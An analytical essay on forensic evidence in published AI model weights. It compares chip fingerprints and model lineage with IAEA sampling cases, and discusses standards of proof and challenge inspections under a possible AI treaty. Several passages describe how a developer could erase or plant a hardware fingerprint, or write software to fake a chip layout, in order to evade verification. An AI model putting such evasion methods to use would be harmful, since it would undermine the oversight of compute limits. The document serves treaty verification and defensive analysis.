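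In the autumn of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One was a building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Early pictures showed two storeys and trenches that might have held pipes from the plant. In later pictures earth covered the lower storey. When inspectors visited in September, before they saw the photographs, they found what seemed to be a one-storey building with military equipment inside. The other place had a pattern of round and square holes typical of waste sites at Soviet-supplied research reactors. Soil and newly planted trees had since covered it too.

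The agency first asked informally to visit both sites and take samples. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which it had never before demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that the sites were military. It also objected to the agency's use of third-party information, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency answered that its own samples and North Korea's statements had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore the pictures.

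The IAEA's board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the NPT, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

Blix, the director general, reported North Korea's refusal of access as the breach. He also told the Council that the agency's findings pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, but the agency never established the amount. The laboratory results mattered because they gave the agency a reason to request access that was hard to dismiss as a political pretext, though North Korea still accused the agency's staff of joining a hostile plot.

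The Council responded mildly, voting in May to "invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but kept inspectors away from the two sites.

The IAEA had a second chance to reconstruct the reactor's history in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel. The agency wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and measure whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the fuel too quickly for that and offered samples from the storage pond instead. The inspectors declined because they could not know which part of the core a rod in the pond had come from. Inspectors would face a similar problem if a developer gave them a saved copy of a half-trained model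 without proof of which run produced it.

At the end of 1995 the agency still could not verify North Korea's report of May 1992. By then the United States had negotiated a freeze of the programme and put off the question of the missing plutonium for at least five years. In Fischer's account, the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium there was, as long as North Korea stopped making more.

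### Iran's second-hand particles

In early 2003 Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium in centrifuges. Before Iran introduced any nuclear material, the IAEA took swipe samples from the pilot section to get a baseline, as it does at every such plant. On 11 June it told Iran that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared no such material and said it had never enriched any uranium.

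In August Iran said that the contamination had come in on imported parts. It therefore had to abandon its February claim that its engineers had developed the centrifuges from published information and computer simulation. The agency's experts had recognised an early European design, and Iran now conceded that it had received drawings and components through foreign intermediaries.

The IAEA later took about 300 samples. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes several groups of particles.

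| Uranium-235 in the particles | Where inspectors found them |
|---|---|
| Under 20 percent | Most of the contaminated parts made in Iran; also imported parts |
| About 36 percent | A workshop in Tehran, mainly in one room, and balancing machines moved from there |
| About 54 percent | Imported parts, rotors built from them, the workshop, and a chemical trap at the pilot plant before it started up |
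| Up to about 70 percent | Imported parts, the workshop and its balancing machines |

Inspectors found highly enriched particles on imported parts but seldom on domestic ones, which fitted Iran's explanation that the imported parts were already contaminated. The agency concluded that the data tended "on balance" to support this explanation for much of the contamination. But information from the country that had supplied most of the parts suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had come from elsewhere. The agency did not rule out that Iran had enriched uranium itself, secretly imported enriched uranium, or bought contaminated equipment from an unknown source.

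To go further, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier. The parts had come from Pakistan through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist in its weapons programme. Pakistan, which is not a party to the NPT, refused to admit inspectors and at first resisted handing over samples, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). It eventually helped, and *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited its "active cooperation" with good progress on the question.

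In August 2005, more than two years after the first result, the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005) quoted an unnamed Western diplomat who confirmed that the traces came from imported equipment. The United States had alleged that Iran produced the material. According to the Arms Control Association, the official finding was slightly weaker. The agency found that most of the highly enriched particles came from the Pakistani parts but could reach no definite conclusion about the rest.

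Iran's explanation of the particles was largely right, but it had lied about its programme. In October 2003 it admitted that it had fed uranium into centrifuges at the Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002, and that it had run a separate laser enrichment programme. Sampling also helped to extract some smaller admissions. After inspectors found depleted uranium in laboratory waste, Iran acknowledged experiments with material it had reported in 1998 as lost in processing. When depleted uranium was found elsewhere in Tehran, Iran suggested it came from shielded containers received from abroad. The agency compared the particles with samples from the countries concerned and agreed that this was possible.

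### A fingerprint that came with the base model

A Brazilian university that published a fine-tuned Kimi K3 would be in Iran's position. Its model would show a Blackwell pattern inherited from Kimi K3, and the university's true explanation would sound like an excuse.

An examiner could check the university's explanation much faster than the IAEA checked Iran's. Kimi K3 is public, so she would only have to compare the two sets of weights, which takes seconds or minutes. The result would also be less ambiguous. Uranium particles can move between machines that have never been part of the same device, and the IAEA thought that shared measuring equipment might have contaminated Iran's domestic parts. Starting values get into another model only if somebody copies weights, so a developer that claims to have inherited its Blackwell pattern should be able to name a parent model whose other weights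 also resemble its own. Only a great deal of further training would obscure the resemblance.

Suppose instead that a company says its model descends from another firm's unreleased base model, which it bought or received from a former employee. The examiner would then need the other firm's weights, just as the IAEA needed Pakistan's samples, and that firm might not want to admit it had supplied them. The explanation would be worth pursuing even if it cleared the company of training, because it would point to whoever trained the base model.

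Iran's samples were also informative because inspectors could compare domestic parts with imported ones. Parts of an AI model can be compared in the same way. Kimi K2.7-Code mixes Hopper and Blackwell patterns, so a claim of inheritance might be true of most of such a model but not all of it.

### The building at Dair Alzour

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new building before it admitted IAEA inspectors in June 2008.

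Samples from that one visit contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium that Syria's declared inventory did not account for. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely because the particles' composition and shape did not fit uranium munitions. Syria refused for years to let the agency return or see three other places that might be connected with the building. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

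The particles made Syria's explanation less believable, but a few specks of natural uranium could not show what the building had been. That conclusion relied on other information, including images from before the bombing. Syria could delay the rest of the inquiry by not letting inspectors return.

An examiner of a published model does not need a second visit, because she already has all of its weights. But she would face the same problem as the IAEA if she needed information outside the weights, such as training logs or the location of the developer's chips, and the developer declined to provide it. Repeating the tests on the weights would not help.

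### Custody and laboratories

A swipe is useful only if people believe that it came from where inspectors say it did and that nobody contaminated it on the way. The IAEA labels samples so that laboratories don't learn the country or place of collection, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016). To test the laboratories, the IAEA also mixes in blind control samples whose contents it already knows. In 2021 it collected more than 470 samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of them.

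Published model weights need fewer handling safeguards than environmental samples. A company posts the files under its own name, and anyone can compare hashes to confirm that two copies are identical. A swipe sample is small and analysis may use it up, but a hundred laboratories, including one chosen by the accused company, can each have the whole model. North Korea could dispute the IAEA's measurements only by offering explanations, whereas DeepSeek could run DePue's test on its own files.

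Anyone who held a file of leaked or captured weights could have edited it before the examiner received it, and a hash shows only that later copies match the examiner's. Investigators would need to record who seized the machine, when they copied it and who has had the copy since, much as they would for a swipe sample.

The blind controls are worth copying. The hardware behind DePue's 24 test models was already public, so anyone who had read the announcements could know the expected answers. A neutral laboratory could fill matrices with random numbers on several kinds of rented chips, including an AMD chip set to 148 units, train some of the matrices a little, and send them out without names. This might take a few days. A real model would be harder to disguise because its size and layout usually identify it, but an examiner could be given isolated rows.

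The nuclear system's other strength is its reference samples, but these are easier to produce for model weights in one respect. Nobody could make new samples of the uranium that contaminated Pakistan's old centrifuges, so the agency had to wait for Pakistan to provide them. An examiner who wants to know what a B300 chip does with a given random seed can rent one and test it. She would lose that advantage if a developer used its own chips, or private software that uses random numbers in an order she doesn't know.

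### Erasing a trace, or planting one

Physical traces are hard to remove. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's sample laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen where a speck of dust remains however much you clean. Iran denied access to the Tehran workshop in February 2003, moved the equipment out and renovated a building there. Inspectors who took swipe samples in August still found highly enriched uranium particles, though they could no longer see the equipment in place. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Iran bulldozed everything at another site, Lavisan-Shian, before the agency arrived, but vacuum equipment that had once stood there carried uranium particles.

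Weights are much easier to clean. The rows for unused tokens gave DePue his best evidence, but a developer could overwrite them with new random numbers from an ordinary processor, and the model would work exactly as before. The faint resemblance to the starting values elsewhere would be harder to remove because those weights affect the model's answers, but more training or a little added noise would weaken it.

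A developer could also insert a false pattern. North Korea couldn't change how fast plutonium-241 decays or use chemical treatment to give its waste the right share of plutonium-240, but a developer can change the numbers in a model file. A company that had used Blackwells could fill its model's unused rows with values in the Hopper layout to make it look as if it had used licensed H200s. Someone trying to incriminate a rival could put a Blackwell pattern into a leaked copy of the rival's model. An examiner might notice that the unused rows didn't match the faint traces in the rest of the weights, if those traces had survived.

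After publication, the advantage shifts from the developer to the inspectors. A developer can take its model down but cannot retrieve the copies, so it has to remove every trace before release, including those that no one yet knows how to read. Companies that released models before November 2026 didn't know about DePue's test. A treaty body could archive all published frontier models on the day the treaty took effect, as a baseline like the one the IAEA took at Natanz. The archive would give it the seeds, layouts and lineages of models made before anyone had reason to disguise them.

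### What the file lacks

An inspector knows where she took each swipe sample. At the Tehran workshop, the 36 percent particles were concentrated in one room, so the agency knew where to look and what to ask. A model's weights don't reveal where it was trained. An examiner can sometimes put two related models in order, but she cannot calculate the year of a training run, because nothing in the weights decays.

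The lack of waste to examine may be the bigger loss. The IAEA caught North Korea by checking its plutonium against the waste from the same process. A published model corresponds only to the plutonium. The equivalent of the waste is the record that training leaves in the data centre, such as logs, checkpoints, power readings and discarded runs, and the developer keeps all of it.

Wasil and colleagues point to a different IAEA precedent, the use of satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. In North Korea, the images were useful in combination with the samples. The samples gave the agency grounds to doubt the declaration, and the images helped it decide which sites to ask to visit. A finding from a model's weights could also give grounds for doubt, but knowing where to look next is harder with AI. The waste from producing several kilograms of plutonium takes up more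 than a thousand cubic metres and has to be stored somewhere, whereas an operator can delete logs and put the chips to other work the day after a training run ends.

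## How strong is forensic evidence from a model, and what standard of proof could it meet?

Whether a finding from a model's weights could justify a penalty, and not just raise doubts, depends on how often such findings mislead. An examiner who reports a Blackwell fingerprint could be wrong in three ways:

- The match could be a coincidence.
- The match could be real but come from another chip or from unusual software, in which case she has misread the pattern.
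- She could be right about the chip, but the developer could have an innocent explanation for it.

### What a sigma value covers

Sigma values measure only the risk of coincidence. At 20 sigma, the weakest result DePue reported, a single random try would match with a probability of about 10^-89. Allowing for all 6 trillion combinations in his search raises this to about 10^-76, so the risk of coincidence is negligible if his statistical model is sound.

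A high sigma value does not reduce the risk of misinterpreting the evidence. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that some chip or program nobody has considered leaves the same layout as a B200, the risk of error is about one in a thousand whether the match is at 20 sigma or 1,385 sigma, because that chip or program would match just as well as a B200.

Tom's Hardware reports that when DePue changed the processor and thread counts in his reconstruction, it no longer matched. This shows that the count matters, but not that only a Blackwell can have that count. AMD's MI300X is known to have it when the operator switches off the right number of units, and an in-house program that sets the number of threads by hand could also produce it.

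The evidence counts against a more ordinary explanation, a change in software. If a new version of PyTorch had started dividing random numbers differently in early 2026, new models would look different from old ones even on the same chips. By the release dates Unemployment Labs lists, DeepSeek's V4 models came out in April with a Blackwell pattern, while MiniMax-M2.7, released the same month, and Ant's Ling-3.0-flash, released in August, still fit Hopper. The dates alone don't settle the question, because companies don't all update their software at once, but DePue also got both patterns by running an unmodified copy of PyTorch on the two types of chip.

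Innocent explanations are the hardest of the three to deal with, because better laboratory work doesn't reduce them. For example, FBI examiners measured trace elements in bullet lead for decades, and some told juries that two bullets with the same composition probably came from the same box. A National Research Council report found in 2004 that the chemical analysis was sound but didn't support that conclusion, because one batch of molten lead could produce an enormous number of bullets. The FBI stopped using the method the following year.

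A Blackwell fingerprint has a similar weakness as evidence of smuggling, because a chip that a Chinese firm uses abroad could leave the same pattern as a smuggled one. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese firms use computing in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia can legally export Blackwells. Tom's Hardware cites Tencent's recent deal with Oracle as an example of access that American companies are free to sell. Soha reports that in November 2025 the start-up INF Tech came under suspicion of using about 2,300 Blackwells on servers in Indonesia.

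### Twenty-four models and no errors

The main evidence against misreading is that DePue's method agreed with the developer's announcement for all 24 models whose hardware was public. If the cases are independent and the method's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in 24 cases is (1 − p)^24. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 11.7 percent, so by the usual 95 percent convention the result is compatible with any error rate up to about 12 percent.

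That figure covers errors of every kind, but the error that would harm an innocent company is classifying a non-Blackwell model as Blackwell. Only tests on models that started on other chips can detect this error. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, one of the 24, did use Blackwells, so classifying it correctly is not evidence about false alarms. The next table shows how the limit depends on the number of non-Blackwell models tested, assuming the method classifies all of them correctly.

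| Non-Blackwell models tested | Highest false-alarm rate still compatible with no errors |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If half of the 24 models had started on other chips, the limit would be 22 percent. It would be higher still if some of the models shared a base model or came from the same company's software, because the tests would not be independent. Fingerprint examiners have been tested in much larger trials. In an FBI-backed study published in 2011, they made six false matches in roughly 4,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers.

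These limits reflect the small sample of 24 cases, and the true false-alarm rate is probably much lower. We know why the processor count changes the layout, and anyone can read the PyTorch code that does it. A method with a known mechanism needs fewer trials than one that rests on an examiner's judgement. But any remaining errors would probably come in groups, since a company whose private software imitated the Blackwell layout would produce a false match in every model it released.

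### From a match to a probability

The probability that an accusation is true after an examiner finds a match depends on how probable it was beforehand. Suppose that 100 developers have released models and 10 of them used undeclared Blackwell chips. The examiner detects 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 12 percent of the others. On average, she flags 8 of the 10 violators and 10.8 of the 90 honest developers, so the probability that a flagged developer is guilty is 8 ÷ 18.8, or 43 percent.

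The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the match separately from the starting probability. It is the chance of a match if the accusation is true divided by the chance if it is false, here 80 ÷ 12, or 6.7. To apply it, we convert the starting probability to odds and multiply:

odds after the match = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 6.7 gives about 0.74 to 1, which is a probability of 43 percent, as before. The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm rates, with the detection rate still at 80 percent.

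| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.7 | 6% | 43% | 87% |
| 5% | 16 | 14% | 64% | 94% |
| 1% | 80 | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

An inspectorate that searched every published model without specific suspicion would begin with a low starting probability, near the left of the table, where even a 1 percent false-alarm rate leaves more than half of the flagged developers innocent. An investigator who had good reason to suspect a company would start further right. The examiner should therefore report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting probability to whoever has the other evidence in the case.

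The same match can have very different likelihood ratios for different accusations. Suppose a test identifies Blackwell chips perfectly, but 40 percent of the developers who smuggled nothing had rented Blackwells abroad. If the accusation is "this company used smuggled chips", the chance of a false match is then 40 percent. Every smuggler's model matches, so the ratio is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5, and a 10 percent prior probability that the accusation is true rises only to 22 percent. Evidence of where the chips were would improve this, but extra test models would not.

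A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. At the original rates, finding no match would lower a 10 percent suspicion to about 2.5 percent. If violators learned to clean their weights and the examiner caught only 20 percent of them, the same result would lower it only to 9 percent. The Blackwell study has made that kind of cleaning easier, so a negative result will probably reassure investigators less in future.

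### What a second source adds

Three mediocre pieces of evidence can be stronger together than one good one, because the likelihood ratios of sources that make their mistakes independently multiply. A whistleblower's report with the same ratio of 6.7 would raise the probability from 43 percent to 83 percent, and a third such source would raise it to 97 percent.

Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence when one mistake makes the other more likely. If the whistleblower had read the examiner's report and partly repeated it, backing half of her false alarms, his report would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 (80 ÷ 50). It would raise the probability from 43 percent to 54.

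Most press coverage of the Blackwell study adds no independent evidence. The Vanguard, for example, cites Tom's Hardware for the test with altered processor counts, and Tom's Hardware was describing DePue's work. If DePue was wrong, both outlets would be wrong too, as would any others that repeated them.

Outlook India reports a White House allegation that Moonshot had GB300 servers and used others in Thailand. This is much more useful, because a flaw in DePue's analysis of random numbers could not have caused the allegation. Together, the allegation and the analysis make it quite likely that Moonshot had access to such servers. They are weaker evidence of a breach, because Moonshot might have rented the chips in Thailand lawfully, which would fit both sources.

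It is harder to say whether the official and press claims are independent. The Information's 2025 report about DeepSeek and the American official's statement two months later could both be based on the same intelligence. An investigator must also not count a claim twice. If the official's statement is why she starts with a 50 percent suspicion of DeepSeek, she cannot use it again as corroboration.

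Evidence about China as a whole does little to support a case against one company. The Vanguard mentions that Nvidia B300s were exposed on China Telecom's network, which is good evidence that some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips are in the country. That exposure would be about equally likely whether or not MiniMax used smuggled chips, so its likelihood ratio for that accusation is close to 1. The same applies to Epoch AI's trade figures for Malaysia.

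### The standards of proof

Different authorities require different amounts of certainty before they act.

| Decision | Wording of the test | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a company to the US Entity List | "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | Involvement, or a significant risk of it, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests |
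| US administrative penalty | Preponderance of the evidence | A violation is more likely than not |
| US criminal conviction | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Every element of the offence, normally including intent |
| IAEA board's referral of a state to the Security Council | The agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" | Doubts that the agency cannot resolve |
| Findings on chemical attacks in Syria by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | "reasonable grounds to believe" | A reasonable basis for attributing the attack |

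The Entity List is a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A committee of government departments decides who goes on it, without a hearing. Listing does not require a violation, so lawful rental is not a complete defence. If the committee regarded DeepSeek's access to Blackwells as a threat, it could list the company even if every chip had been in a Malaysian data centre with the correct paperwork.

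A preponderance of the evidence means a probability above 50 percent. Judges seldom put a number on reasonable doubt, but most people would want well over 90 percent. Prosecutors must meet that higher standard for each element of the crime, so a very strong forensic match cannot make up for weak evidence about who bought the chips or what they knew.

The IAEA's wording puts the burden on the state. In 1993 the board only had to show that the agency could not rule out that North Korea had diverted plutonium. Negotiators could write the same test into an AI treaty, and a Blackwell pattern that a party failed to explain would then be enough for a referral. The rule would need to protect honest parties, since a state might be unable to explain a pattern inherited from a foreign company's model. At the other extreme, the International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges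 of exceptional gravity against a state.

### Where each kind of evidence fits

The four kinds of model evidence differ greatly in strength. These placements are judgements about how well the evidence would prove a particular fact, not guilt.

| Evidence | Fact it could prove | Reasonable cause | Preponderance | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | One model descends from another | Yes | Yes, unless further training was extensive | Yes, for a lightly retrained copy |
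| Chip type | A particular type of chip created the starting values | Yes | Yes, for the best-tested models | Perhaps for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after outside replication |
| Compute estimate | Training took more than the declared chips could do | Yes, if the gap is clear | Only with a large gap | No |
| Capability anomaly | Training took more than the developer declared | Hardly, on its own | No | No |

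Lineage evidence is the strongest kind when the suspected parent model is public, because the accused company's expert can repeat the comparison in minutes. The Pangu and Solar Open disputes show that it can still fail badly if the accuser picks a measure on which unrelated models score high. A court would want to know how many unrelated pairs of models reach the same score.

The evidence of chip type is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because DePue reproduced its surviving rows on a physical B300 and could rule out AMD. He did neither for Ling-3.1-flash, as a lawyer for Ant Group could fairly point out.

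Even an imprecise compute estimate could meet the civil standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a party's declared chips could do at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate has a factor-of-three error either way. If the examiner had no prior view, an estimate 1.5 times that ceiling would mean a 73 percent chance that the real run exceeded it, which is enough for a preponderance. Reaching 95 percent would take an estimate three times the ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the length of the run and on utilization, and the accused party has better information about both. According to The Vanguard, DePue has no confidence in his chip counts, and a judge would hardly give them more weight than he does.

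A model can be unexpectedly capable for many lawful reasons, so its capabilities alone can't prove undeclared training. An inspector who judged GPT-5's training by its capabilities would have wrongly accused OpenAI of hiding most of it. Unexpected capability is still a reason to ask the developer questions.

### Getting the evidence into court

In US federal trials, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert witness. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have weighed together whether others can test the technique and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether its users follow set standards, and whether experts in the field accept it. These questions matter most in criminal trials because administrative judges in export cases follow looser rules of evidence, though an accused company would raise them in public anyway.

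The hardware fingerprint does well on testability. Anyone with the published weights, the seed and a rented chip can try to prove DePue wrong, which most forensic methods don't allow. It does worse on peer review, since DePue published the report himself, as Kasanmascheff notes. The community of experts who might accept the method barely exists yet, and 24 cases give only a loose limit on its error rate.

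The study has so far had little independent checking that a court could use. A defence lawyer could not question its anonymous reviewers, and Soha found no outside group that had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Gaps in DePue's public repository would also have kept an outsider from rerunning the whole study.

The method also needs a written protocol that defines a match before the test begins. Soha counts 461 of V4-Flash's 469 selected rows as reproduced by the B300, while *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* counts 445. Both counts are defensible because 16 rows were highly correlated with the chip's output but not identical to it. The choice between them hardly matters for V4-Flash, but it could decide the result for a model with only a dozen surviving rows.

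Blind tests like the IAEA's, if large enough, would give the error rate that courts ask for. If examiners raised no false alarms on 299 unlabelled sets of weights from chips other than Blackwells, they could claim a false-alarm rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. They should report "no answer" separately, since counting it as correct would make the method look more accurate than it is. The test should include weights from AMD chips with 148 or 152 active units, even though examiners would probably fail on them, because an error rate is useful only if the test includes hard cases. Even a perfect score would not show how well the method works on private software that the testers had never seen.

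An examiner should also preserve the files, because a developer can withdraw its model or replace it with a cleaned version. She should record where and when she downloaded the weights and calculate their hash before she starts. US federal rules let a party authenticate a digital copy with a certified hash instead of live testimony. She should also keep the exact software versions and a log of every combination she tried, including the failures, because the threshold for a convincing match depends on how many she tried.

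Forensic reports need as much care as model weights. The version of DePue's study on his site gives a figure of $150 million to $200 million for each of the largest clusters, while Financial Express reported $200 million to $300 million for some of them. The difference does not affect the fingerprint, but a defence lawyer would ask about it first. An expert witness would need every dated version of the study and a reason for each change.

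## Could a forensic finding trigger a challenge inspection?

An inspection is meant to find out whether someone broke a rule, so a government needs less evidence to request one than to impose a penalty. A fingerprint in a released model could easily justify questions to another government, but it would seldom justify an inspection because it doesn't show which building to search.

### How existing treaties turn suspicion into access

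A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one treaty party requests because it suspects another of a violation. The best-known version is in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any party request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control. The request goes to the convention's Executive Council and to the director-general, who must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

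The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets and propose alternatives to full access, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it has complied. The inspectors report how well the state cooperated. The council then considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

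The convention encourages parties to ask questions first. A state has ten days to answer a request for clarification, and the council can have experts examine the answer. But a suspicious party may skip this stage and demand an inspection at once.

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the convention has been in force since 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later. Governments presumably fear that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would respond with a request of its own.

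The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, makes an inspection harder to trigger. Any party can request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote in favour. The request must be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, information that states have gathered by national technical means, or both, so a defector's story would not be enough by itself. The treaty is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

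The IAEA itself can request a special inspection if the information a state has supplied is not adequate for the agency to do its job. It must then consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access, although the agency's board can call on the state to act without delay. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, North Korea refused one in 1993, and the agency never demanded one in Syria. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can visit nearly any location.

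Baker explains that treaties need challenge inspections because satellite images can be ambiguous and an intelligence agency may have forged the documents it shares. Other states may therefore not believe an accusation until inspectors have looked for themselves. Published weights largely avoid the problem of forgery, because the accused state can test them too.

### What the AI proposals borrow

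*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is the most detailed text for AI. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility.

A party with a concern would notify the other party, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the concerned party could request a challenge inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year.

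The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

| Procedure | When the inspection goes ahead | Fewest council members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unless the council votes it down | 31 of 41 |
| Test-ban treaty | If 30 members vote for it | 22 of 51, by withholding their votes |
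| Draft by Scher and colleagues | If every member agrees | 1 |

The veto could be dangerous because the draft also lets a party with credible evidence of a violation take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort. A state that could not get inspectors in might take those actions instead. The voting rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention would work better, though the US and Chinese governments would be less likely to sign a treaty that used it.

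Wasil and colleagues also suggest challenge inspections modeled on those for chemical weapons. Inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, read activity logs, examine records of large training runs and look for signs of tampering. Counting chips needs no new technology, so Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead treats on-site inspection as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on its model inspection agreement.

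The phrase "credible information" is broad enough to cover a fingerprint in a published model. If negotiators preferred the test-ban treaty's wording, they would need to list model analysis as permitted evidence. Otherwise, an accused state could object that an outside researcher's study did not count as national technical means.

### A model with the wrong chip

Suppose a treaty requires every party to declare its advanced chips and their locations. It takes its reply times from the draft by Scher and colleagues and its voting rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Country A has declared only H200s and Huawei Ascends. A company there publishes a model, and a laboratory in country B finds that the model's unused rows fit a chip with 148 processors.

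| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory saves the files, records their hash and finds the match |
| 2–14 | Two laboratories in other countries, one of them friendly to A, repeat the test on rented chips |
| 15 | B asks A for clarification and encloses the seed, the layout and the matching rows |
| 16 | A acknowledges the request |
| 20 | A replies |
| 21–40 | Experts check the reply, with limited access to the company's records |
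| 41 | If doubts remain, B requests an inspection, and the council has 12 hours to stop it |
| 42 | Inspectors enter the site |

B is making an unusually precise claim, that somebody created the model's starting values from one particular seed, in the layout of a 148-processor chip. If the chip was a Blackwell, this happened between around the end of 2024, when Nvidia began shipping that generation, and the model's release. A can therefore look for specific records. If B had only a satellite picture of an unexplained building, A would have to prove that nothing improper had happened inside it.

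The earliest possible training date could matter by itself. A company accused of breaking a new limit on training might say it finished the model before the treaty took effect. That defence would fail if the pattern fitted only a chip that went on sale later.

A's reply would probably be one of these:

| Reply | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model inherited the pattern | A parent model whose other weights also match | Anyone, if the parent is public |
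| The company rented chips abroad | Invoices and job records | The cloud provider, in another country |
| The company's software writes this layout on H200s | The program, with proof of its age | The company |
| An undeclared chip only created the starting values | Later checkpoints and training data | The company |
| The chips arrived recently and A had not yet reported them | Delivery and customs records | The seller and A's customs service |

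### How the developer could clear itself

The simplest record for the company to hand over is a checkpoint saved before the first training step. The pattern would still be there, because the checkpoint must contain the surviving rows, but the experts could see whether the rest of the starting weights have the same layout. If only the spare rows fit a 148-processor chip, the company may have added them later on a different machine, as Moonshot probably did with part of Kimi K2.7-Code. The experts would also check that the trained weights still faintly resemble the checkpoint, in case it came from another model.

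If the company blames its software, the experts can run its program on one of A's declared H200s. If the chip reproduces the surviving rows bit for bit, an H200 could have created them, and the examiner was wrong to infer a Blackwell.

However, this test is easy to cheat, because once the examiner publishes the layout, any competent programmer can write code that imitates it on an H200. The company would need to show that its program is older than the accusation, for example with a dated copy on somebody else's server. Older models would be even better evidence, because the company can't alter files that thousands of people downloaded years ago. If it already used the program in 2023, before Blackwells existed, the models it published then should also have the 148-processor layout.

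The claim that an undeclared chip only created the starting values needs a different test. The company could give the experts two successive checkpoints and the data it used between them. The experts could then repeat that stretch of training on an H200, and they should choose which stretches to test. Because chip types round differently, an exact match would be good evidence that the company used H200s, or other chips with the same arithmetic, for that stretch. A mismatch wouldn't prove guilt, since many large training runs contain random variation that nobody can reproduce.

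A cloud provider's invoices are harder to falsify than the company's own logs, because the provider and its bank each have their own copy. A company's claim that it rented computing power could therefore be among the easiest explanations to confirm, if the provider's government cooperates.

All of this would answer only the question about one model. It would not clear A of hidden training in general.

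### The missing address

A challenge inspection needs a place to inspect. Under the annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser is to give the site's coordinates, to the nearest second if possible. Under the test-ban treaty, an accuser would often have a location from the start, because seismic stations that detect an explosion also show roughly where it happened. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

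Model weights provide no comparable information about location. Even the American official's claim about DeepSeek's chips, as The Decoder reported it, gave only Inner Mongolia as their location. That region covers about 1.2 million square kilometres, roughly 1,200 times the largest inspection area the test-ban treaty allows.

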